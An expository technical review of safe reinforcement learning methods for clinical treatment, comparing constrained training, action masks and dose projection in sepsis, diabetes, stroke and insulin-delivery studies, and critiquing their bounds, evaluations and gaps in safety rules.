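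Each $V$ is an expected discounted total. The function $\hat g$ is 1 when the guardian marks a combination as outside and 0 otherwise, so the first budget limits how often the policy strays from the records. The costs $c_j$ come from clinical limits, which in the sepsis experiment are an oxygen saturation of at least 92% and a urine output of at least 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour. Training needs both kinds of budget because clinicians sometimes treat patients unsafely, and a policy that stays within the records could copy them.

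In the theoretical version, the guardian draws the smallest polynomial-bounded region that leaves out at most a chosen share of the recorded combinations. Yan and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the guardian's budget stays inside the range of the records for the first $H$ steps with probability $1-\delta-\beta$. Here $\delta$ is the chance that the guardian drew the region wrongly and $\beta$ is the chance that the policy leaves it. They also prove that if the developer tightens the clinical budgets enough to cover the model's errors, the policy will, with high probability, meet the original budgets on real patients. This guarantee covers expected cost, so an individual patient's oxygen saturation may still fall below 92%.

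The guarantees also need a great deal of data. One part of the bound on the model's error is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N\,h^{2n+m}}}$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded steps, $h$ is the width of the neighbourhood over which the model averages similar patients, $n$ is the number of state variables and $m$ the number of treatments. With 13 variables and 2 treatments, the exponent is 28. If $h$ is 0.5, then $h^{28}$ is about one in 268 million, so the bound says nothing useful until the records contain hundreds of millions of steps. The experiment used 18,923 stays of at most 18 steps each, or about 340,000 steps.

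The sample size that Yan and colleagues give for the guardian looks too small. For 99% confidence and a gap of 0.01 between the theorem's two tolerance levels, their formula requires only 16 records. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard basis for such bounds, would require about 23,000 independent records. The tested system also replaced parts of the theoretical version with simpler nearest-neighbour and kernel-based methods. The evidence for OGSRL is therefore mainly experimental.

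Yan and colleagues trained one policy with the limits on oxygen and urine but without the guardian. The model predicted fewer unsafe states under this policy than under the clinicians' care, but the policy agreed with clinicians on only about 0.004% of decisions. Its score for abrupt changes in vasopressor dose was 50.5, against 4.34 for clinicians. The policy had apparently met the limits by moving into regions where the model was wrong. Adding the guardian raised agreement to 55% and lowered the score for abrupt changes to 4.34.

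The full method had an estimated mortality of 1.4%, compared with 6.3% under standard care. A fall of that size from better dosing of fluids and vasopressors alone would be extraordinary, and only a clinical trial could confirm it. Adding the guardian to conservative Q-learning raised agreement with clinicians from 79% to 91%, but raised estimated mortality from 4.9% to 5.5%.

Yan and colleagues contrast the guardian with shielding, which corrects actions while a policy is running. The guardian acts only during training, so once the policy is in use, the method does not check whether a real patient has left the range of the records or whether the next dose is safe.

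### Safety between decisions

OGSRL assesses the patient every four hours, so a dangerous change can begin and end between two assessments. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy that chooses both the treatment and the time until the next assessment. Its constraint requires that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the patient stays within the limit at every moment of the treatment.

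A program cannot check every moment, so the method applies a stricter limit at each assessment. Let $g(x)$ be the patient's lactate minus the maximum allowed, so that a positive value is a violation. Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues receive too little oxygen. The tightened condition has the form

$$g(x_k)+L\cdot\Delta(x_k,\delta t_k)\le 0$$

where $\Delta$ is an upper bound on how far the patient's state could move during the interval $\delta t_k$, and $L$ is the most that $g$ can change per unit of movement. If the limit is 8.5 mmol/L and lactate could rise by 1.5 before the next assessment, it must be at most 7.0 now. The theoretical bound grows exponentially with the length of the interval, so a patient close to the limit needs either an early reassessment or a different treatment.

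Each assessment may miss this condition with probability at most $\alpha/(2K)$ for a treatment with up to $K$ decisions. With eight decisions and $\alpha=5\%$, that is about 0.3%. The proof assumes that the developer has a valid bound on how quickly the patient can change. In the experiments, Wang and colleagues replaced the calculated bound with a constant margin, because a margin that varied with the interval made training unstable. Their procedure for estimating the margin from data compares only the states at the start and end of an interval, so it can miss a peak in between.

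The method was tested on a simulator of a single sepsis patient from MIMIC-III, with eight decisions per treatment. Of the four algorithms, CPO and PCPO take a cost limit into account in each policy update, while SAC and TRPO maximise reward alone. The table gives the share of simulated treatments that stayed within the lactate limit.

| Algorithm | Constraint on lactate | Policy chooses the intervals | Equal intervals |
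|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Yes | 100% | 0.6% |
| PCPO | Yes | 99.6% | 4.6% |
| SAC | No | 25.8% | 0% |
| TRPO | No | 3.2% | 0.2% |

The constraint worked only with flexible timing. With equal intervals, constrained training produced policies that almost always broke the limit. Either no policy could meet the limit on that schedule, or the algorithms failed to find one. A developer would have had to test the trained policies to discover the violations.

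The 100% figure also depends on how Wang and colleagues defined safety. They counted violations only from hour 20 onwards, and their lactate limit of 8.5 mmol/L is high. They note that clinicians consider lactate above 2 mmol/L abnormal, that mortality is significantly higher above 4, and that their limit may not reflect how urgently intensive care units treat raised lactate. Mean lactate was 6.2 mmol/L under the policy that scored 100%.

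### The same constraint on a different patient

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the same group, uses a stricter limit and many more patients. It has a separate simulator for each of 770 sepsis patients, 70 of whom are set aside for testing. Each simulator combines simplified equations for how the organs interact with a neural network that corrects the equations. At each decision, the benchmark counts how many of three limits are broken: lactate of 4 mmol/L or more, oxygen saturation of 88% or less, and a vasopressor dose at or above a ceiling. It allows an average of at most 0.1 broken limits per decision over the 20 decisions in a 96-hour treatment.

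The policies were trained on three kinds of simulator: the test patient's own, one fitted to 10 similar patients, and one fitted to 100 patients. All were then tested on the test patient's simulator. The table shows the share of time that lactate was below 4 when decisions were made at equal intervals. TRPO and PPO are standard algorithms that learn by trial and error, and each was used with and without a Lagrangian cost term.

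| Training simulator | TRPO | Lagrangian TRPO | PPO | Lagrangian PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's own | 93.2% | 97.5% | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| 10 similar patients | 92.2% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 89.4% |
| 100 patients | 91.2% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 90.8% |

On the patient's own simulator, the constraint reduced the time above the limit from 6.5 hours to 2.4 with TRPO. For policies trained on other patients, it made no consistent difference. The multiplier rises only when violations in the training simulator exceed the budget, so it does not adjust for a new patient who responds differently to the same dose. Kwon, Lamp and Feng also found violations on unseen patients when they tested eight constrained algorithms in diabetes. A hospital would be in the situation shown in the lower two rows, because it has no simulator fitted to the complete course of a patient who has just arrived.

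The averages also don't show the large differences between patients. Most stayed below the lactate limit throughout, while a few who began with high lactate accounted for most of the excess. Part of their excess was already present when the policy took over, and training could influence only how quickly that part ended.

Under Lagrangian TRPO, the share of safe time fell when the policy chose its own intervals, from 97.5% to 96.0% for policies trained on the patient's own simulator and from 91.5% to 88.4% for those trained on similar patients. One likely reason is that MedGym's training cost is computed only at decision times, with no margin for the time between them. A policy can therefore meet its budget even if lactate rises above the limit during a long interval.

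Constrained training controls only the harms that the developer includes in the cost function. In a second experiment, on acute low blood pressure, the cost function covered high blood pressure, raised lactate, low urine output and low oxygen, but low blood pressure only reduced the reward. The experiment used synthetic patient data and 10 test patients. Policies trained on the whole group kept mean arterial pressure at or above 65 mmHg for 53% of the time with equal intervals, compared with 78% for policies trained on the patient's own simulator.

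Wang and colleagues warn that none of these simulators can confirm how a patient would have responded to a different treatment. They describe MedGym as a way to compare algorithms, not as a validated model of individual patients.

### A condition on every step

A budget over a whole treatment allows some unsafe steps. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Type 1 Diabetes* (European Control Conference, July 2026), Baldisseri, Lops and colleagues compared such a budget with a condition that applies to each one-minute step of insulin delivery. They tested both on virtual adults with type 1 diabetes, whose meals varied randomly in time and size.

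The Lagrangian policy had three budgets. Glucose could be below 90 mg/dL for at most 5% of the time and above 140 mg/dL for at most 20%. Insulin still active in the body had a ceiling of 6 units by day and 3 at night, and the third budget allowed an average excess of up to 0.10 units over it.

The alternative, a barrier–Lyapunov actor–critic, uses the same glucose limits differently. For the lower limit, let $h(s)=G-90$, where $G$ is the current glucose. The barrier condition is

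$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\eta)\,h(s_t)$$

with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1 and glucose is 110, so $h$ is 20. After the next step $h$ must be at least 18, which means that glucose may fall to 108 but no further. The permitted fall shrinks as glucose gets closer to 90, and a patient who starts above 90 never crosses it. If glucose is already down to 80, the condition requires it to rise to at least 81. A matching condition covers the upper limit of 140, and a Lyapunov condition requires the expected future distance from 120 mg/dL to shrink by a set fraction at each step.

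If every step met the barrier condition, the limit would be a hard one. During training, however, Baldisseri and colleagues turn the condition into a penalty on

$$\phi=\max\big(0,\;(1-\eta)h(s_t)-h(\hat s_{t+1})\big)$$

averaged over a batch of recorded steps. Here $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the next state predicted by a simple linear model of the patient. As in the method of Wei and colleagues, safe steps do not offset unsafe ones and the weight on the penalty only grows, which makes it stricter than a cost budget. It is still a penalty on an average, and the prediction can be wrong.

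Baldisseri and colleagues also tested ordinary reinforcement learning without constraints and the Yale protocol, a set of written rules that hospitals use to adjust insulin infusions. The averages over ten virtual patients were:

| Method | Time between 90 and 140 mg/dL | Time below 90 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Yale protocol | 27.5% | 12.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without constraints | 42.7% | 15.6% |
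| Lagrangian | 39.0% | 7.5% |
| Barrier–Lyapunov | 40.1% | 3.6% |

Patients spent half as much time below 90 under the step-wise method as under the Lagrangian one, and no less time between 90 and 140. Time below 90 also varied less across patients, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points under the step-wise method and 6.7 under the Lagrangian one.

The Lagrangian policy did not meet its budgets. Glucose was below 90 for an average of 7.5% of the time, above the 5% maximum. Baldisseri and colleagues give a full three-day breakdown for one patient. Under both constrained policies, this patient's glucose never fell below 70 but was above 140 for 45% of the time, more than twice what the Lagrangian budget allowed. Meals can raise glucose faster than insulin lowers it, so perhaps no policy could have met both budgets. In that case, the multipliers rise to the caps set by the developer,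 and those caps determine how the policy trades high glucose against low.

The result for the barrier–Lyapunov policy also contradicts the paper's claim that the policy ensures feasibility at each step by construction. If the policy had met the upper barrier condition at every step, glucose that started at or below 140 would have stayed there.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the step-wise condition, because the two constrained policies used different underlying algorithms. The paper also mentions a projector that acts as a filter while the Lagrangian policy is running, so some of that policy's safety may not come from training.

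### Planning around a limit

None of these methods guaranteed that every individual decision would respect a limit. But training can change earlier decisions to account for a limit that will matter later, which a filter added afterwards cannot do.

Suppose a patient is limited to 4 g of paracetamol a day and can have a 1 g dose at six times, four hours apart, starting at 6 a.m. Her pain is mild during the day and severe at night, so a dose is worth 1 point at each of the first four times and 3 points at each of the last two. A policy trained without the limit recommends all six doses. A filter then allows the first four and blocks the two at night, for a total of 4 points. A policy trained with the limit, and with the amount already taken as part of its state, also keeps her to 4 g, but it skips two daytime doses and gives both night-time ones, for a total of 8 points.

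The lactate experiment offers some evidence of the same effect in a more complex setting. Among the policies that chose their own intervals, the two with a constraint had mean SOFA scores of 7.9, while the two without had scores of 8.6 and 8.9 (lower is better). A constraint only rules out policies and cannot raise the best achievable reward, so the unconstrained algorithms must have settled on policies worse than the best available. Wang and colleagues suggest that the limit on lactate kept the policy away from treatments that improve the score for a while but leave the patient unstable. They add that the differences in SOFA are modest and may not matter clinically.

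When a limit applies to the patient's state, whether any safe option remains can depend on planning ahead. A filter that blocks the next dose of insulin cannot remove insulin that is still active, but a policy penalized for low glucose during training can learn to give less insulin two hours earlier.

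## Removing forbidden treatments from the list of options

When a policy chooses from a short list of treatments, a filter called a mask can enforce an action limit by removing the forbidden treatments before each choice. Game-playing programs often use masks to rule out illegal moves. According to *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), developers either write masks by hand from knowledge of the field or train a model to produce them. A developer can write the metformin rule by hand.

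In 2023, Nambiar and colleagues tested a mask on their diabetes policies. They stated the task as a constrained problem with thresholds of zero, for which the penalty weight in Lagrangian training has no finite limit. They avoided this by training the policy without the safety rules and applying the rules only when it made a recommendation.

### How the mask chooses

For a patient in state $s$, the software first applies every rule to find the feasible set, $A_F(s)$. It then recommends

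$$\pi_c(s)=\arg\max_{a\in A_F(s)}Q(s,a)$$

which is the permitted treatment with the highest Q-value. The Singapore system has 13 options and four rules:

- If eGFR is below 30, remove "start a biguanide" (the group that includes metformin).
- If eGFR is below 45, remove "start an SGLT2 inhibitor", a drug that makes the kidneys pass more glucose into the urine.
- If the patient has had pancreatitis, remove "start a GLP-1 receptor agonist", a drug that imitates a gut hormone.
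- If the patient is over 70, remove "start a sulphonylurea", a drug that makes the pancreas release more insulin and can cause hypoglycaemia.

Suppose the man with an eGFR of 27 is 74 years old, has never had pancreatitis and currently takes only acarbose, a drug that slows the digestion of starch. The Q-values below are invented.

| Option | Q-value | After the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Start metformin | 3.4 | Removed (eGFR below 30) |
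| Start an SGLT2 inhibitor | 3.2 | Removed (eGFR below 45) |
| Start a sulphonylurea | 3.0 | Removed (over 70) |
| Start a DPP-4 inhibitor | 2.9 | Permitted |
| Start a GLP-1 receptor agonist | 2.7 | Permitted |
| Maintain current doses | 2.5 | Permitted |
| The other seven options | Below 2.5 | Permitted |

The policy's first choice is metformin, but the mask removes it, so the policy recommends a DPP-4 inhibitor, a tablet that prolongs the action of the body's own gut hormones. If the man were 68 with an eGFR of 50, no rule would apply and the policy would recommend metformin. The mask changes a recommendation only when the policy's first choice is forbidden.

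Unlike a fixed penalty, the mask would remove metformin even if its Q-value were 300. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026), a theoretical paper, raises another objection to penalties. Whether an action is permitted is a fixed fact, and a penalty mixes it with a reward that varies by chance, so the program has to learn from noisy totals something it could have looked up. The paper studies problems in which checking an action takes a lot of computation, such as testing a building design by simulation. Checking an eGFR against 30 takes almost none, so a clinical developer has even less reason to rely on a penalty for such a rule.

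A mask also requires no retraining when a rule changes. If a hospital lowered the age limit for sulphonylureas from 70 to 65, a programmer would change one number. However, the unchanged Q-values are still based on the assumption that the policy can choose any treatment at later visits. A mask also requires a list of treatments, so for a dose on a continuous scale, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes projection as the counterpart.

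### When the rules leave nothing

A masked policy can recommend a treatment only if at least one passes every rule. In the Singapore system at least one always does, because the four rules can remove at most four of the 13 options. "Maintain", for example, is always available.

Other sets of rules can conflict. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained policies on records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients to choose among six strategies for preventing further clots. Three of the strategies use antiplatelet drugs, two use anticoagulants, and the sixth is conservative treatment. One rule removes the antiplatelet strategies for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, because guidelines call for an anticoagulant instead. Another removes the anticoagulant strategies for patients with severe kidney failure. Together, the two rules remove all five drug strategies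 for a patient with both conditions.

Rhee's software falls back on a conservative treatment if the mask removes every option. For these patients, the quality of the recommendation depends on the developer's choice of fallback and not on the learned values. Withholding clot-preventing drugs, for example, avoids bleeding but leaves a patient with atrial fibrillation exposed to another stroke, so it would often be better for the software to report the conflict and leave the decision to a doctor.

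### The records and the policies

Nambiar and colleagues used 1,302,461 outpatient visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in the Singapore Diabetes Registry, an average of 18 visits each. They randomly divided the patients into groups for training (60%), for choosing settings (20%) and for testing (20%), and repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds.

The records are very unbalanced. Clinicians chose the most common option, no change, at 64% of visits and the least common at 0.01%, or roughly 130 visits. They left the prescription unchanged at 51% of the visits where HbA1c was above the 7% target. Nambiar and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect clinical inertia, a failure to strengthen treatment when needed, for example because the consultation is too short.

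Conservative Q-learning (CQL) tends to reproduce such habits. To counteract this, Nambiar and colleagues also trained it on resampled records. In their most aggressive version, "under+oversampling", each of the 13 options appears equally often. This cuts the most common option's share to about an eighth of what it was and multiplies the rarest option's share by 776. Resampling makes CQL more likely to recommend rare treatments, but the extra records are copies, so they add no information about what those treatments do.

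For comparison, they trained a double deep Q-network (DDQN), a widely used form of Q-learning. It uses one neural network to pick the best next treatment and another to estimate its value, which reduces overestimation of treatment values. It does not penalize treatments that are rare in the records.

### How often the policies broke the rules

Nambiar and colleagues measured how often each policy satisfied each rule before masking. For the metformin rule, this is the share of visits with an eGFR below 30 at which the policy did not recommend starting metformin. The figures are averages over the three seeds.

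| Rule | Clinicians | CQL ($\alpha=1.0$) | CQL, under+oversampling | DDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new metformin, eGFR below 30 | 99.6% | 99.3% | 97.3% | 90.0% |
| No new SGLT2 inhibitor, eGFR below 45 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 88.1% |
| No new GLP-1 drug after pancreatitis | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| No new sulphonylurea over age 70 | 98.1% | 98.7% | 93.1% | 93.1% |

CQL followed the safety rules nearly as well as the clinicians did, and slightly better on sulphonylureas, although it was never given the rules. Nambiar and colleagues expected this because clinicians usually follow safety guidelines and CQL stays close to what clinicians do. CQL matched the recorded decision at 62.5% of visits, compared with 1.5% for DDQN.

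CQL's result may be partly due to starting fewer drugs, which gave it fewer chances to start a forbidden one. All four rules forbid starting a drug, so a policy that recommended "maintain" to every patient at every visit would always satisfy them all. CQL recommended no change or a change of dose far more often than DDQN did. When HbA1c was above target, DDQN recommended a higher dose or a new drug at 97.5% of visits, compared with 37.8% for CQL and 40.3% for clinicians.

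The resampled policy recommended stronger treatment at 76% of above-target visits, which may be what many of these patients needed. But it also recommended a new sulphonylurea at 6.9% of visits by patients over 70, more than five times as often as ordinary CQL did. A mask is therefore more useful to developers who want a policy that is less passive than current practice.

With the mask, every policy satisfies all four rules at every visit, provided the recorded values are correct. The intervention rate, the share of all recommendations that the mask changes, is at most 2.7% for ordinary CQL, because its violation rates add up to 2.7%. In Rhee's stroke study, the learned policy's violation rate was 6%, and the mask corrected every violation.

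### What happened to the estimated value

Nambiar and colleagues used weighted importance sampling to estimate the value of each policy before and after masking. The table gives means and standard deviations over the three seeds.

| Policy | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| CQL ($\alpha=1.0$) | 3.653 ± 0.983 | 3.698 ± 0.947 |
| CQL, undersampling | 5.082 ± 1.062 | 5.763 ± 1.235 |
| CQL, under+oversampling | 5.721 ± 0.392 | 4.668 ± 1.692 |
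| DDQN | −3.055 ± 1.577 | −0.190 ± 3.152 |

The clinicians' own decisions scored −6.741 ± 3.549. Undersampling is a milder form of resampling that only thins out the common treatments.

For ordinary CQL, the mask made almost no difference, which fits its low violation rate. DDQN appeared to gain almost 3 points, while the policy with under+oversampling appeared to fall from 5.721 to 4.668 and no longer had the highest score. That is a fall of 18%, though Nambiar and colleagues describe the effect on the CQL policies as only a small drop.

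None of these changes is clearly distinguishable from chance. With three seeds, and treating the scores before and after masking as independent, the loss of 1.05 points is about one standard error and DDQN's gain is about 1.4 standard errors. Comparing the scores seed by seed might give a more precise estimate, because both scores for a seed come from the same patients, but this can't be done from the published means and standard deviations.

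The estimates also rest on few patients. If CQL's 62.5% agreement with clinicians were independent from visit to visit, only about 3 of the roughly 14,400 test patients would match it throughout a course of 18 visits. The actual number is likely higher, because agreement is probably concentrated in stable patients whose treatment rarely changes, and patients with few visits match more easily. DDQN agreed with clinicians at 1.5% of visits, so hardly any patients could match it throughout. Rhee cites the imbalance between treatments in these same diabetes records, up to 6,400 to 1, as a reason importance sampling is unreliable.

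To avoid weights of zero, Nambiar and colleagues treated each policy as slightly random, giving the recommended treatment a probability of about 0.99 and any other a probability of about 0.01. If the mask changes a recommendation to match what the clinician did, that patient's weight rises about 99-fold. The mask can therefore change a policy's score substantially by changing how much each patient counts, even if the recommended treatment is no better.

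The before-and-after comparison may not isolate the mask's effect either. In an appendix, Nambiar and colleagues compare masked policies that they selected by their scores after masking. If they selected the masked policies in the main results the same way, the two columns may describe differently trained networks. After masking, the under+oversampling policy's rate of recommending stronger treatment at above-target visits fell from 76.1% to 68.5%. This suggests a different network, because the drop is large for a policy whose most frequent violation occurred at 6.9% of the visits to which the rule applied.

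A mask could still improve a policy's true value. Forbidden treatments are rare in the records, so when the policy ranks one first, that treatment's Q-value may be inflated and the next option may be better. Some developers use masks only for this purpose and remove every treatment that is rare in the records. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) show in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* that a policy masked this way has a single value on a widely used sepsis benchmark, whereas an unmasked policy's value depends on outcomes that the benchmark's designers had to invent.

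### A bound on the cost of masking

Nambiar and colleagues call the mask an "intuitive heuristic" and support it with a theoretical result, Property 1, which bounds how far the masked policy can fall short of the best policy that obeys the rules.

Let $V(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy. Write $\pi^*$ for the best policy without rules, $\pi^*_c$ for the best policy that obeys them, $\pi$ for the learned policy and $\pi_c$ for the learned policy with the mask. The shortfall splits into three parts:

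$$V(\pi^*_c)-V(\pi_c)=\big[V(\pi^*_c)-V(\pi^*)\big]+\big[V(\pi^*)-V(\pi)\big]+\big[V(\pi)-V(\pi_c)\big]$$

The first bracket is zero or negative because adding rules cannot raise the best achievable reward. The second is the learned policy's shortfall before masking.

The third bracket is the reward lost through masking. Imagine the same patient treated under $\pi$ and under $\pi_c$, with the same chance events. The two courses are identical until $\pi$ recommends something forbidden. If it never does, the total rewards are equal. Let $p$ be the probability that it does so at least once. In that case the totals can differ by at most $(\bar r-\underline r)/(1-\gamma)$, where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards at a visit, because the discount factors add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Therefore

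$$V(\pi^*_c)-V(\pi_c)\;\le\;V(\pi^*)-V(\pi)+p\,\frac{\bar r-\underline r}{1-\gamma}$$

The published version of the bound is looser because it adds up $p$, the probability that a forbidden recommendation occurs at some point, over all visits. For a patient with 18 visits, the sum counts $p$ 18 times, although the proof requires it only once. A sum would make sense if each term were the probability of a forbidden recommendation at that particular visit, since those probabilities add up to at least $p$.

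Even the tighter bound is too loose to be of much use for diabetes. The reward at a visit ranges from −6 to 1. Nambiar and colleagues' learning rate and update interval match the defaults in d3rlpy, the software library they used, so their discount factor was probably also the default, 0.99. The multiplier is then $7/0.01=700$. If 1% of patients ever receive a forbidden recommendation, masking could reduce the policy's value by up to 7 points under this bound, almost twice the estimated value of the masked CQL policy.

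$p$ refers to a patient's whole course of treatment. If 0.5% of recommendations were forbidden, independently at each of 18 visits, 8.6% of patients would receive at least one, and the allowance would be 60 points. Summing the discount factors over only 18 visits reduces the multiplier from 700 to about 116, but the allowance is still 10 points.

The bound is so loose because it assumes that a single changed recommendation turns the best possible future into the worst possible one. A standard result in reinforcement learning, the performance difference lemma, gives the exact loss:

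$$V(\pi)-V(\pi_c)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(Q^{\pi}(s_t,\pi(s_t))-Q^{\pi}(s_t,\pi_c(s_t))\big)\Big]$$

Each term is zero unless the mask intervenes, in which case it equals the difference in true value between the forbidden treatment and its replacement. For the 74-year-old man, the difference was $3.4-2.9=0.5$. If the mask intervened at 0.5% of visits with an average difference of 0.5, the loss over 18 visits would be at most 0.045 points. The formula also justifies choosing the permitted treatment with the highest Q-value, because that makes each term as small as possible. However, the formula holds for true Q-values, and a developer has only estimates.

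### Starting a drug and staying on it

The metformin rule in this system removes "start a biguanide" from the list when the eGFR is below 30, but it does not cover patients who already take metformin. Suppose a woman began metformin when her eGFR was 55, and it has since fallen to 27. The mask leaves "maintain" and "increase the dosages" on the list. Either would keep her on a drug she should no longer take, yet the system would record full compliance with the rule.

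The labelling that the FDA required in 2016 advises against starting metformin in patients with an eGFR between 30 and 45. For patients already taking it, the labelling says doctors should reassess the benefits and risks if eGFR falls below 45, and stop the drug if it falls below 30.

| Patient | FDA labelling | Options the mask leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Not on metformin, eGFR 27 | Do not start | Starting is blocked |
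| Not on metformin, eGFR 40 | Starting not recommended | Starting is allowed |
| On metformin, eGFR 40 | Reassess benefits and risks | Maintaining and increasing are allowed |
| On metformin, eGFR 27 | Stop | Maintaining and increasing are allowed |

The mask matches the labelling only in the first row. The last row is the most serious mismatch, and a stricter mask could not fully fix it, because none of the 13 options stops a drug. The closest is "decrease the dosages". If the mask removed "maintain" and "increase", the woman might still receive a lower dose of metformin, or the old dose plus an additional drug. A mask can only remove options, so the developer has to include the safe action in the list first.

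The options also aren't specific to one drug. If the woman takes metformin and insulin, she may need to stop metformin and increase insulin. "Increase the dosages" covers both drugs, so the mask must either allow an increase in metformin or block an increase in insulin. Guidance summarised by the American College of Physicians (ACP, 2022) recommends reducing metformin to 1,000 mg a day at an eGFR of 30 to 44. To enforce that limit, the software would need the name and dose of each drug.

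The other three rules have the same gap. A patient who develops pancreatitis on a GLP-1 drug can be told to continue the drug, and so can a patient who turns 71 on a sulphonylurea. The compliance figures therefore describe only new prescriptions. Clinicians' 99.6% compliance for metformin doesn't show how many patients with an eGFR below 30 were still taking it.

Even a rule about starting metformin can fail if the software works only with drug groups. The FDA's list of products containing metformin includes tablets that combine it with another diabetes drug, such as the DPP-4 inhibitor sitagliptin. After masking, the software recommended starting the 74-year-old man on a DPP-4 inhibitor. A doctor who prescribed the combined tablet would give him metformin despite the rule.

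Two years earlier, Sun, Bee and colleagues (2021) had closed part of this gap in *Effective Treatment Recommendations for Type 2 Diabetes Management Using Reinforcement Learning*, with a system built from the same Singapore registry and nearly the same 13 options. As with a mask, clinical rules first select the candidate drugs and learned values then rank them, but the rules also depend on the current prescription. The system does not recommend a higher dose of metformin at an eGFR below 45, and below 30 it recommends stopping the drug. That advice must come from the rules, because stopping is not among the 13 learned options.

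### Old and missing measurements

The mask applies its rules to the values on file. Nambiar and colleagues included a visit only if the patient had an HbA1c measurement from the past month and an eGFR measurement from the past year, so the eGFR could be almost a year old. If a patient's eGFR was 34 eleven months ago and is 27 today, the mask compares 34 with the cutoff of 30 and allows metformin.

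Under the FDA labelling, everyone taking metformin should have their eGFR tested at least once a year, so a year-old value might be recent enough for routine monitoring. People at higher risk of kidney problems, such as the elderly, should be tested more often, and everyone should have an eGFR before starting the drug. An old value is most likely to give the wrong answer for patients near the threshold. A developer could add the age of the measurement to the rule, for example by removing "start metformin" unless the patient has an eGFR of at least 30 from the past three months. The software could then request a blood test instead of silently choosing another drug.

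Missing values need similar care. Sun and colleagues filled gaps in laboratory data with the patient's most recent value from the past year or, if there was none, with the median of all patients. This is a common way to prepare training data. The average eGFR in their main evaluation group was above 80, so a patient who had never had a kidney test would probably be assigned a value well above every metformin threshold. Safety rules that used the same filled-in data would treat unknown kidney function as healthy.

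Sometimes the data lack an entire category of information. Rhee wrote two more rules for the stroke system, one for statins in patients with liver disease and one for drug allergies. Neither could work because the registry had no columns for those conditions. The mask blocked every violation of its four active rules, but it would have let through a drug the patient was allergic to.

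## Trimming a proposed dose to the permitted range

A mask chooses from a list, but an insulin pump can deliver any dose on a continuous scale. For such doses a filter can use projection, which replaces a forbidden dose with the nearest permitted one. If $a$ is the proposed dose and $A_F(s)$ is the feasible set, the filter delivers

$$\tilde a=\arg\min_{\hat a\in A_F(s)}|\hat a-a|$$

A permitted proposal is its own nearest permitted dose, so it passes through unchanged.

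Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, tested a projection on virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, a planner proposes an insulin dose based on readings from a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor worn on the body. A component called the Safety Layer then applies two limits. The dose must be between 0 and 3.0 units, and it may differ from the previous dose by at most 0.75 units. Together, the limits give the range

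$$\max(0,\;a_{t-1}-0.75)\;\le\;\tilde a_t\;\le\;\min(3.0,\;a_{t-1}+0.75)$$

where $a_{t-1}$ is the previous dose. The layer moves any proposal outside this range to the nearer end. The range always contains the previous dose, so these two limits can never conflict and leave nothing permitted, as the rules of a mask can.

### When the nearest permitted dose is too high

Suppose the previous dose was 0.5 units and the planner proposes 2.6, perhaps because glucose is rising after a meal. The permitted range is 0 to 1.25, so the patient gets 1.25 units. The limit protects her if the proposal came from a single faulty reading. If the planner keeps proposing 2.6, the next two doses are 2.0 and 2.6 units, so the limit delays a persistent error by only ten minutes.

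Suppose the previous dose was 2.0 units, glucose is falling and the planner proposes 0. The permitted range is 1.25 to 2.75, so the layer delivers 1.25 units. If the planner keeps proposing 0, the next dose is 0.5 units and the one after that is 0. The patient has then received 1.75 units since the planner first proposed to stop. If the previous dose had been 3.0 units, she would receive 4.5 units. The virtual patients used 46.2 units a day on average, or about 0.16 per cycle, so 4.5 units is more than two hours' supply. These totals follow from the published formula; Zhang and colleagues did not observe them in a patient.

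The problem arises because the limit on change is symmetric, even though too much insulin is more dangerous in the short run than too little. *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* (Ozaslan, Deshpande and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that can suspend insulin at any cycle and has only upper limits on the dose. During the day, the ceiling is four times the patient's basal rate, the background rate of delivery programmed into her pump. When choosing a dose, the controller also penalizes going above the basal rate 65 times as heavily as going below it.

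### Permitted doses that add up

A limit on each dose does not limit the total delivered over time. If the previous dose was zero, Zhang and colleagues' layer would allow doses of 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25 units, then 3.0 units in each of the next nine cycles. The total would be 31.5 units in an hour, more than two-thirds of what the average virtual patient used in a day. OpenAPS, an open-source project for people who build their own automated insulin systems, warns of the same problem in commercial pumps. A pump limits the size of a single bolus (a dose given all at once) but generally not how often it gives one, so software that repeated a command by mistake could deliver a lethal amount.

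Developers can prevent this by also limiting *insulin on board*, the insulin from earlier doses that is still active. In the controller of Ozaslan and colleagues, a dose may be at most

$$u_{\text{basal}}+\max\Big(0,\;\frac{G-G_{\text{ref}}}{CF}-\text{IOB}\Big)$$

where $G$ is current glucose, $G_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference level, $CF$ is the amount by which one unit lowers glucose, and IOB is the insulin on board. Consider again the woman who took a correction dose at a glucose of 190 mg/dL and another at 185 an hour later. Suppose her reference level is 110 and one unit lowers her glucose by 40. Her first correction is 2 units. At 185 she needs about 1.9 units, but if 1.5 units of the first dose are still active, the formula allows only about 0.4 more on top of the basal dose.

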